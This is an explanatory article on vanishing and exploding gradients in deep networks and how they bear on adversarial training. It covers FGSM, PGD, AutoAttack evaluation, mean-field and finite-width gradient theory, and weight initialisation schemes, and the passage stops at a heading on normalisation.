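# Vanishing and exploding gradients in deep networks and their effect on adversarial training

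## How gradients are used to train a network and to attack it

Deep neural networks, the many-layered functions behind most modern image and language software, are trained using gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers giving how much the network's error would change if each of its adjustable settings moved slightly. The training program computes this list from the last layer back to the first, and along the way the numbers can shrink towards zero (vanishing gradients) or grow without limit (exploding gradients). Both make training difficult, because the early layers receive either almost no usable signal or one that is far too large.

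Adversarial training is the main method for making networks resist small hostile changes to their inputs, such as an alteration to a photograph too faint for a person to notice. It uses gradients first to find the change to the input that makes the network err, and then to adjust the network so that it no longer errs there. Bad gradients can disrupt either step. The US standards agency NIST (2025) names adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proven resilient, though it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and makes training take much longer. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still describe it as a leading defence.

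### Layers, loss and the two passes

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a colour picture of 100 × 100 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 30,000 numbers in total. A classifier maps these numbers to a label, such as 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat.

Neurons are the parts of that map. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function

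$$\nu(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b).$$

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant $b$ (the bias) and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to the result. A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The network's parameters, $\theta$, are the weights and biases of all its layers. Most papers call all of them "the weights".

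The sigmoid activation function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Another activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

In a plain network, each layer feeds the next. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual network, which adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, $y = F(x) + x$, so the signal also has a direct path around the block.

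Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. At $p_y = 0.9$ the loss is about 0.1, and at $p_y = 0.01$ it is 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one small move,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. In practice each move uses a small random batch of training examples (a mini-batch), hence the name stochastic gradient descent. A separate test set, which plays no part in training, shows whether the network has learned something general or has only memorised its examples.

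Each gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. In the forward pass, each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer before, starting with the image, and the loss is computed from the final output. The backward pass, or backpropagation, works from the loss back to the first layer. At each layer, it uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs to compute the derivatives with respect to its weights and its inputs. The optimiser uses the weight derivatives for the update, and the input derivatives are passed to the layer below. At a sigmoid, the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the local slope $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). Every layer contributes factors of this sort, and the gradient vanishes or explodes when their product becomes very small or very large.

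### Two gradients from one backward pass

In ordinary training, the backward pass stops at the weights of the first layer. It can also continue to the input pixels, which Teymourian and colleagues describe as a backward pass "extended by one layer to include the input layer". Training uses the weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Attacks use the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input.

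A single sigmoid neuron shows the difference between the weight gradient, which is used in training, and the input gradient, which is used in attacks. Let its weights be $w = (2, -1)$, its bias 0 and its input $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, and let the correct label be 1. The weighted sum is $z = 0.8$, the neuron gives label 1 a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $0.69 - 1 = -0.31$. Both gradients use this derivative, so they share nearly all of their computation. Multiplying it by the input gives the weight gradient, $(-0.155, -0.062)$, and multiplying it by the weights gives the input gradient, $(-0.62, 0.31)$.

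In a deep network, the weight gradients and the input gradient pass back through different numbers of layers. The gradient for the last layer's weights comes almost directly from the loss, while the gradient for the first layer's weights passes back through all the layers above. The input gradient passes back through every layer, so it accumulates the full effect of depth.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

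An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. According to NIST, two groups, one led by Christian Szegedy and one by Battista Biggio, independently discovered in 2013 how to use gradients to produce such inputs. Both assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and all its weights and can therefore compute the input gradient.

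The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker can change every value by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Some papers write this budget as $\varepsilon = 8$ or, rounded, $\varepsilon = 0.031$. A change that uses the full budget everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free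 Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses an $\ell_2$ budget of only 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but an $\ell_2$ attacker may concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without the norm and budget.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why 3% is enough by showing how many changes, each too small to see, add up to a large one. If every input to a weighted sum moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. With a CIFAR-10 image as input and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the sum rises by about $96m$.

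The same reasoning gives the attack. If the loss were linear in the input, the most damaging change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget would move every value by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the input gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

For the single neuron above, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM moves the input from $(0.5, 0.2)$ to $(0.4, 0.3)$. The weighted sum drops to 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.47. FGSM finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss for such a neuron, but for a deep network it gives only an approximation, which is accurate only to the extent that the loss is nearly linear within the budget.

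Projected gradient descent, PGD, copes with a curved loss by taking several smaller steps and computing a fresh gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the projection also keeps every pixel within the valid range from 0 to 1. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale, for training on CIFAR-10. Seven such steps could cover 14 levels, so the search has room to cross the allowed region and change direction on the way.

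PGD can still stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss even though an input elsewhere has a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The searches ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches would rarely do much better on those networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be isolated points with higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

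### One step of adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also made training on such examples practical. Szegedy's group had already tried it, but their search was too slow to repeat at every update, whereas FGSM needs only one extra backward pass. The new loss was the average of the losses on the clean image and its FGSM version. They tested it on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but the digits stay readable because their pixels are nearly all ink or no ink. The error rate of a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on FGSM examples. A network trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, so the benefit came from the gradient's direction. The 17.9% measures resistance to FGSM alone, and later work showed that networks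 trained this way can fail badly against PGD.

Mądry and colleagues put the whole procedure into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. With PGD as the attack, one training step goes as follows.

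1. Draw a mini-batch and add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Run a forward and a backward pass, take the input gradient, move each image one step along its sign, and project.
3. Repeat the second step until the chosen number of attack steps is complete.
4. Run a forward and a backward pass on the final perturbed images, with their correct labels, and take the weight gradient.
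5. Update the weights and discard the perturbed images.

Adversarial training with 10-step PGD needs eleven backward passes per weight update, ten for the inner search and one for the update itself, while ordinary training needs one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training with $K$ attack steps takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with 7-step PGD took 5,418 minutes, about seven times as long and close to the estimated factor of eight.

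Most of these passes compute a gradient that goes unused, because the inner search discards the weight gradient and the outer update discards the input gradient. The method of Shafahi and colleagues uses both. It trains on each mini-batch several times in a row, and each backward pass updates the perturbation and the weights together. With eight repeats and proportionally fewer passes over the data, training took 785 minutes. The network withstood a 20-step PGD attack on 46.8% of test images, compared with 45.8% for the network trained with 7-step PGD, but its accuracy on clean images was a little over one percentage point lower.

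The fourth step in the list computes the weight gradient as if the perturbed image were fixed, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner search has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, since ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues instead rely on evidence from their training runs, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

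### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. These three figures are upper limits on the network's real robustness, because a better attack could find errors that these attacks missed.

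A weak or badly tuned attack thus makes a defence look good, and people testing their own defence have little incentive to tune the attack well. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack with fixed settings so the tester has nothing to tune. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, each using a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradient, so it can expose defences that merely make the gradient useless.

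Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. Adversarially trained models lost much less accuracy, and one from Mądry and colleagues dropped by three points, to 44.0%.

AutoAttack has since become the usual way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard covering more than 120 models, uses it for its CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence, because a defence could overfit to AutoAttack without being robust to other attacks.

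## Why gradients vanish or explode in early layers

### A chain with one neuron per layer

The effect of depth is easiest to calculate in a network with a single neuron in each of its $d$ layers. With sigmoid activations, neuron $l$ computes

$$z_l = w_l\, a_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad a_l = \sigma(z_l),$$

where $a_0 = x$ is the input and $a_d$ is the output. Suppose the first weight, $w_1$, rises slightly. Then $z_1$ changes by $x$ times that amount, $a_1$ by $\sigma'(z_1)$ times the change in $z_1$, $z_2$ by $w_2$ times the change in $a_1$, and so on up to the loss. The chain rule multiplies all these rates together:

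$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = x\,\sigma'(z_1)\cdot \big[w_2\,\sigma'(z_2)\big]\big[w_3\,\sigma'(z_3)\big]\cdots\big[w_d\,\sigma'(z_d)\big]\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_d}.$$

In the gradient of the first layer's weight, each later layer contributes a factor equal to its weight times the slope of its activation function. The gradient of the last layer's weight, $a_{d-1}\,\sigma'(z_d)\,\partial L/\partial a_d$, has no such factors because no layers follow it.

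The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, at $z = 0$. Each later layer multiplies the gradient by a weight times the sigmoid's slope, so if all the weights are 1, ten later layers multiply it by at most $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one millionth. For the gradient to grow, a typical factor has to exceed 1, which requires a weight above 4. Even factors close to 1 have a large effect over many layers. Fifty factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.005, and fifty factors of 1.1 to about 117.

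Nielsen (2015), in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, treats vanishing and exploding gradients as two symptoms of one problem. The gradient in an early layer is a product of terms from all the later layers, and this product is unstable when there are many layers. All layers can learn at a similar speed only if the terms nearly balance out, which is very unlikely without some mechanism to balance them.

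### Early work on recurrent networks

Hochreiter (1991), *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* ("Investigations of dynamic neural networks"), a student thesis at the Technical University of Munich, was the first analysis of this product. It dealt with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own outputs back in as inputs. Unfolded in time, a recurrent network is a deep plain network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. To learn to use an input from 100 steps earlier, the network needs a gradient that can pass back through 100 layers without vanishing.

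Hochreiter noticed that when part of a network was frozen, the remaining weights often grew until they overflowed the computer's number format. A smaller learning rate only delayed the overflow. In small linear examples, Hochreiter traced this to loops in the network. Training became unstable once the product of the weights around a loop exceeded 1 in absolute value. With sigmoid neurons, the error signal usually shrank instead. Their outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an average slope of 0.22, and the weights started with an average size of 0.1. Each step back along a single path therefore multiplied the error signal by about 0.02. The contributions of a network's many paths add up or cancel, but the total still shrank quickly with the number of steps.

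*Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* (Hochreiter, 1998) showed that neither larger weights nor a higher learning rate solves the vanishing gradient problem. Larger weights help only up to a point, because they push the neuron's weighted sum towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope eventually falls faster than the weight grows (unless the bias or other inputs hold the sum near zero). A higher learning rate enlarges every update by the same factor, so early time steps still have far less influence than recent ones.

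Hochreiter's paper also reports a test in which the network had to reproduce the first symbol of a sequence at its end. With a delay of 4 steps, a standard gradient method for recurrent networks succeeded in 78% of trials at a learning rate of 1 and in 22% at a learning rate of 10. With a delay of 10 steps, it never succeeded at any learning rate between 1 and 10. Long short-term memory, an architecture built to keep the error signal constant over time, learned the task in every trial with a delay of 100 steps. This is fairly direct evidence that the shrinking product kept the standard method from learning the task.

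*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) made the problem widely known. It showed that gradient-based learning gets harder as dependencies span longer intervals, and that the difficulty is worst when the network must store information reliably. To hold a value despite noise, a network has to pull its state back after every small disturbance. Each time step therefore shrinks small differences, and a gradient passed back through many such steps shrinks too. A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, traces the difficulty to the product of Jacobian matrices, the many-neuron version of the brackets above.

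### What happens to early and late layers

When gradients vanish, the early layers' weights stay close to their random starting values while the late layers learn at a normal rate. The late layers can still lower the loss somewhat by using whatever features the early layers compute, so the failure can look as if added depth doesn't help. On MNIST, Nielsen's network reached an accuracy of 96.48% with one hidden layer of 30 neurons, 96.90% with two and 96.57% with three. These differences are small and don't identify the cause by themselves, but a third layer that trained properly should not have lowered accuracy.

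When gradients explode, the early layers receive far larger updates than the late ones. Each update can overshoot the weights' best values, as Hochreiter noted in 1991, and it also changes the inputs to every later layer. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate until the early layers are stable, but then the late layers' weights hardly change. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (Philipp, Song and Carbonell, 2017) describes this as a step size that is either too large for the layers near the input or too small for those near the output. A single learning rate cannot solve both problems because it does not change the ratio between the layers' updates.

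### Layer Jacobians and their singular values

In a layer with many neurons, a matrix takes the place of the single weight. Write the layer as $z_l = W_l a_{l-1} + b_l$ and $a_l = \phi(z_l)$, where $a_l$ is now a list of outputs and $\phi$ is any activation function. The layer Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, is

$$J_l = D_l W_l,$$

where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix holding the activation slopes $\phi'(z_l)$. It is again weights times slopes. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each Jacobian in turn, starting at the output:

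$$\nabla_{a_l} L = J_{l+1}^\top\, J_{l+2}^\top \cdots J_d^\top\; \nabla_{a_d} L.$$

Setting $l = 0$ gives the input gradient, which contains all $d$ Jacobians. The weight gradient of layer $l$ is the outer product of $D_l \nabla_{a_l} L$ and the layer's inputs $a_{l-1}$, so it depends on the size of those inputs as well as on the Jacobians of the layers above.

Multiplying many probabilities causes a similar problem because the product becomes too small for the computer to store. Programmers avoid this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* points out that unstable gradients pose risks beyond storage. A first-layer gradient of $10^{-20}$ is useless for training even if the computer stores it exactly.

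A matrix scales a vector's length by a factor that depends on the vector's direction. It turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the matrix's singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The largest singular value is the maximum scaling factor, and for a square matrix, the smallest singular value is the minimum.

One product can therefore explode in some directions and vanish in others. Suppose each of fifty layers has the Jacobian

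$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A gradient of $(1, 1)$ at the output becomes roughly $(117,\ 0.005)$ at the input. The first component has exploded and the second has vanished, with a ratio of about 23,000 between them. This ratio of largest to smallest singular value is the condition number of the product. A learning rate that suits the first component is too small to make much progress along the second.

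The singular values of a product also depend on how the layers line up. If each layer in this example also rotates its output by 90 degrees, a direction that one layer stretches by a factor of 1.1 shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in the next. Each pair of layers therefore multiplies the length of every vector by 0.99. After fifty layers the gradient still has 78% of its original length, even though the individual Jacobians have the same singular values as before. Large singular values in individual layers are thus necessary but not sufficient for an explosion. For recurrent networks, *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the corresponding condition that gradients can explode only if the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix exceeds $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function. For the sigmoid, $1/\gamma$ is 4, the same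 threshold as in the single-neuron chain.

A ReLU has slope 1 for positive weighted sums and 0 for negative ones, so each inactive neuron adds a row of zeros to its layer's Jacobian and passes no gradient back to earlier layers. In a randomly initialised network, about half the neurons in each layer are inactive for a given input.

Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, objects to defining the problem through the condition number because worst-case stretching may be a poor guide to what happens to an actual gradient. A recurrent network multiplies by the same matrix repeatedly, which favours the extreme directions, but a plain network has a different matrix in each layer, and it is unclear how closely its gradient approaches the extremes.

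### The average gradient in wide random networks

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) calculates how the average size of the gradient changes from layer to layer in a network with random weights. It uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the details of many random parts with their averages. The calculation becomes accurate when the layers are wide.

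Let every layer have $N$ neurons, and draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. The division by $N$ keeps the weighted sums from growing with the width. Write $\delta_i^l$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. One step of the backward pass is then

$$\delta_i^l = \phi'(z_i^l) \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ji}^{l+1}\, \delta_j^{l+1}.$$

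Squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights removes all the cross terms, because the weights are independent and average zero. What remains is $N$ squared terms, each with weight variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, so the factors of $N$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^l)^2\big] = \chi\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{l+1})^2\big], \qquad \chi = \sigma_w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)^2\big].$$

Each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by $\chi$, the scaled weight variance times the mean squared slope. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, which is only an approximation because they are the same weights.

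After $k$ layers the mean squared gradient has changed by a factor of $\chi^k$, so it vanishes if $\chi < 1$, explodes if $\chi > 1$ and stays constant only at the critical value $\chi = 1$. With $\chi = 0.9$, a network of 240 layers shrinks it by a factor of about $10^{11}$. In the forward pass, $\chi$ also determines what happens to two slightly different inputs. Their representations become more alike with each layer if $\chi < 1$, until they are indistinguishable, and move apart if $\chi > 1$. Physicists call these regimes ordered and chaotic respectively, so $\chi = 1$ is known as the edge of chaos.

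Schoenholz and colleagues checked the prediction on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using MNIST images. The squared gradient shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate. Most deviations occurred near the critical point, and the researchers attribute them mainly to the networks' limited width.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$, where $\xi$ is the number of layers over which the gap between the similarity of two inputs and its final value shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. In the ordered regime, $\xi = -1/\log\chi$. With $\chi = 0.9$, $\xi$ is 9.5 layers, so the limit is roughly 57 layers. They could not explain the factor of 6 they observed, but it held across both datasets, two optimisers and different training times.

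A further experiment used dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, to separate the size of the gradient from the other information it carries. Dropout can leave the average gradient size stable while destroying the similarity between signals from related inputs. Even when it removed only 1% of the neurons, the deepest trainable networks had about 100 layers. Training a very deep network therefore requires gradients that are the right size and point in a consistent direction for similar inputs.

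For ReLU, the critical condition takes one line to work out. A weighted sum that is symmetric around zero is positive half the time, so the squared slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and its mean is 1/2. Setting $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2 = 1$ gives $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, so each weight needs a variance of

$$\text{Var}(W) = \frac{2}{N}.$$

In a layer of 100 neurons, the weight variance is 0.02, which gives a typical weight size of about 0.14. A variance of $1/N$ would instead make $\chi = 1/2$, and the typical length of the gradient would fall by a factor of about 30 million over fifty layers. For a sigmoid, the mean squared slope is below 1/16, so $\sigma_w^2$ would have to exceed 16 to keep $\chi = 1$.

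Schoenholz and colleagues excluded ReLU from their general framework because its outputs have no upper limit and the forward signal may never settle to a steady size. But a ReLU's slope depends only on the sign of its input, so Hanin could calculate $\chi$ without knowing the signal's size.

### Fluctuations in networks of finite width

The condition $\chi = 1$ fixes only an average, and a product of random factors can be far from its average in most runs. Suppose each layer independently multiplies the squared gradient by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average after fifty layers is also 1. But a typical run has about 25 factors of each kind, which multiply to $0.75^{25}$, or less than one thousandth. The average stays at 1 because rare runs with many factors of 1.5 produce very large values.

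In a real network, the factor at each layer is an average over that layer's neurons. It is close to 1 in a wide layer, which averages over many neurons, but varies a lot in a narrow one. These fluctuations accumulate with depth.

Hanin proved how fast they grow in fully connected ReLU networks with the correct weight variance. Let $n_0$ be the number of inputs, let $n_1, \dots, n_{d-1}$ be the widths of the hidden layers, and let $Z$ be the derivative of one output with respect to one input. The mean of $Z^2$ is exactly $1/n_0$, whatever the depth and the hidden widths. The mean of $Z^4$, which is much more sensitive to rare large values, satisfies

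$$\mathbb{E}[Z^4] \;\ge\; \frac{2}{n_0^2}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = \sum_{j=1}^{d-1} \frac{1}{n_j}.$$

An upper bound of the same exponential form, with a larger constant in front of $\beta$, shows that $\beta$ controls the growth. If all the hidden layers have the same width, $\beta$ is the number of hidden layers divided by the width. Fifty hidden layers of 100 neurons give $\beta = 0.5$, and the exponential in the lower bound is about 1.3. With 10 neurons per layer, $\beta$ is 5 and the exponential is about 12. A network with infinitely wide layers has $\beta = 0$, which is why mean-field theory does not capture the effect.

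Because of these fluctuations, two networks with the same design but different random weights can have gradients of very different sizes, so nobody can choose a reliable learning rate in advance. Within one network, the derivatives for different pairs of inputs and outputs can also differ by orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate suits all the weights. Hanin proved that very deep networks of this kind avoid both problems only if their widths grow quickly enough for $\beta$ to stay bounded.

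For a fixed number of layers and neurons, $\beta$ is smallest when all the hidden layers have equal width. A single layer of 5 neurons adds 0.2 to $\beta$, as much as twenty layers of 100 neurons each.

Hanin supports the link to training with an earlier experiment he ran with David Rolnick. They trained many fully connected ReLU architectures on MNIST, 100 times each, and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20% accuracy. $\beta$ predicted this number well. Because 20% is very low accuracy for classifying ten digits, the experiment measures only how quickly training starts. The theory covers only networks at initialisation and assumes independent weights, and Hanin cautions that it does not carry over directly to convolutional, residual or recurrent networks.

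### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers have measured exploding gradients by the length of the gradient, the size of its individual components or the Jacobian of each layer. Philipp and colleagues argue that none of these measures shows by itself that a network is hard to train. The choice of measure affects which remedies seem to work. For example, changing the widths of the layers can greatly alter the components while leaving the length nearly the same.

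Philipp and colleagues' main argument is that exponentially growing Jacobians can result from a change of units, so they don't prove that a network is hard to train. The slope of a hill is a thousand times larger when measured per kilometre than per metre. Similarly, dividing an early layer's outputs by 1,000 and having the next layer multiply them by 1,000 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but makes the gradient with respect to those outputs a thousand times larger. Doing this progressively across the layers can give any trainable network Jacobians that grow exponentially at any chosen rate. The new network trains just as well, provided the training program rescales each layer's gradient to match.

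They propose a relative measure instead, the gradient scale coefficient. For an earlier layer with outputs $a$ and a later layer with outputs $c$, it is

$$\text{GSC} = \frac{\|J\|_{\text{qm}}\; \|a\|}{\|c\|},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $c$ with respect to $a$, and $\|J\|_{\text{qm}}$ is the root-mean-square factor by which $J$ stretches a vector of random direction. If the coefficient is 3, a random change of 1% in the earlier layer typically changes the later one by about 3%. A change of units cancels out, because it enlarges $J$ and shrinks $a$ by the same factor.

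By this measure, Philipp and colleagues found exploding gradients in a range of popular fully connected designs, including some whose forward signals stay bounded and some with normalisation layers meant to prevent the problem. They conclude that exploding gradients reflect a hard optimisation problem that rescaling cannot remove, and limit how deep a plain network can be and still train effectively. Because any finite network meets their definition if the growth rate is set low enough, they speak of exploding gradients only when an exponential curve fits the coefficient well.

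*Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies*, a study of more than 40,000 trained recurrent networks, also found evidence against the belief that vanishing or exploding gradients during training lead to poor long-term learning. The networks could learn without the strongly stable internal states that the analysis from the 1990s had assumed. The gradient in these networks is still a product of Jacobians, but a very small or very large product does not always prevent learning.

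## How ordinary training keeps gradients in range

Designers now routinely train networks with hundreds of layers by controlling the product of layer Jacobians. They choose starting weights that put each factor near 1, rescale the signals between layers and add shortcuts around blocks of layers. If an update is still too large, the training program shrinks it.

### The size of the starting weights

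The two most common initialisation rules follow from the critical condition $\chi = 1$. For ReLU, this condition requires a weight variance of $2/N$. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, has a slope of 1 at zero. Its mean squared slope is therefore close to 1 when the signals are small, and the condition requires a weight variance of $1/N$.

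Real layers differ in width, so a layer's number of inputs, $n_{\text{in}}$, may not match its number of outputs, $n_{\text{out}}$. In the forward pass, each weighted sum has $n_{\text{in}}$ terms, and a variance of $1/n_{\text{in}}$ keeps the signal constant. In the backward pass, each derivative is a sum of $n_{\text{out}}$ terms, and the gradient stays constant at a variance of $1/n_{\text{out}}$. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a compromise:

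$$\text{Var}(W) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}.$$

For a layer with 100 inputs and 300 outputs, Glorot initialisation gives the weights a variance of 0.005. The mean squared signal halves in the forward pass, and the mean squared gradient grows by half in the backward pass.

Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the initialisation rule to ReLU in 2015, setting $\text{Var}(W) = 2/n_{\text{in}}$. He initialisation keeps the forward signal steady, while each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by $n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}$. One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the intermediate widths cancel when these ratios are multiplied across layers. The overall factor depends only on the widths at the two ends of the network and does not grow with depth.

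Both rules control only an average. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues point out that $\chi$ is the mean squared singular value of a layer's Jacobian. That mean can be 1 even if the individual values vary widely. In a large square matrix of independent random weights with variance $1/N$, the singular values range from almost 0 to 2. Multiplying many such matrices widens the spread, so the gradient grows in a few directions and vanishes in most.

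### Orthogonal weights and a 10,000-layer network

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so all its singular values are 1. The product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. If a network's weight matrices are orthogonal and its activation slopes are close to 1, the Jacobian of the whole network has all its singular values near 1, a property called dynamical isometry. A gradient in any direction then nearly keeps its length. Tanh networks come close to dynamical isometry when the signals are small, but ReLU networks cannot, because the slope of ReLU is zero for about half the neurons in each layer.

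Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by training two plain 4,000-layer convolutional networks with tanh activations on MNIST, one with independent random weights and one with orthogonal weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. Both networks had the same critical weight variance, so the comparison isolates the effect of the spread of singular values. The network with independent weights was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 training steps. The orthogonal network exceeded 60% after one pass through the data and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

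On CIFAR-10, almost all the networks with orthogonal kernels learned their training images perfectly at depths from 32 to 8,192 layers, but test accuracy fell with depth. Xiao and colleagues traced this to the kernels, which spread their weights evenly over neighbouring positions. Each layer therefore blurs the signal slightly, and after thousands of layers little spatial detail is left. They solved this with delta-orthogonal initialisation, which sets every weight to zero except those at the centre of the kernel. The central weights form an orthogonal matrix, so each layer starts out passing on every position separately.

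With delta-orthogonal initialisation, a plain network of 10,000 layers reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Training needed the same number of passes through the data regardless of depth. A 2,048-layer network with evenly spread orthogonal kernels reached about 70% on CIFAR-10.

However, the extra depth did not make the networks more accurate. A network with only 50 layers reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, although it had the advantage of processing the images at full resolution. The very deep networks shrank them early to save computation. Xiao and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. They suggest that shortcuts and batch normalisation help a network learn better functions as well as making it easier to train.

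Initialisation also sets only the starting weights. Training then changes them, and these rules do not keep the matrices orthogonal. Enforcing orthogonality throughout training takes extra computation and is mainly of interest for networks with guaranteed robustness.

### Batch and layer normalisation

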